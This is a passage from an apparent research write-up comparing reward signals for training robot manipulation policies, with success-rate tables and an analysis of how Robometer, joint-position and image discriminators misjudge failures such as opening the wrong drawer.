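| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer with re-rendered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

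The 14.2-point gap between the second and third rows has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the harm carried over to the real robot, though its size is uncertain. The differences in success between the three trained policies are too small to interpret. Robometer's scores were worse for the real videos than in simulation, averaging higher for the starting policy's wrong-object failures (0.59) than for its successes (0.34).

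Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore every object, so it can't correct a reward while a robot trains in a real kitchen. It also hides side effects. If the robot knocked over a glass that the instruction didn't mention, the software would stand the glass up again before Robometer scored the episode.

### What each route removes

Rewards from joint positions and from pretrained visual models fail in different cases, some of which an image discriminator would handle better. The table shows the behavior expected from each reward, given how it works.

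| Situation | Image discriminator | Joint-position discriminator | Frozen visual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on only in the demonstrations | Lower reward for every agent frame | No direct effect | No effect unless the lighting confuses the model |
| Demonstrator moves in ways the agent can't | Can lower the reward | Can lower the reward | Little effect |
| Agent reaches well for an empty spot | Lower reward, if the discriminator uses the objects | High reward | Probably a low reward |
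| Agent opens the wrong drawer | Lower reward, if no demonstration shows it | Lower reward only if the arm's pose differs | High reward |

Without the comparison between expert and agent, the reward also loses a useful correction. In adversarial imitation, the reward for a cue like the raised elbow disappears once the agent has copied it. Robometer stays fixed, so it rewards opening the upper drawer as much at the end of training as at the start. TAD's discriminator keeps training, but it cannot learn to use an object that its eight inputs leave out.
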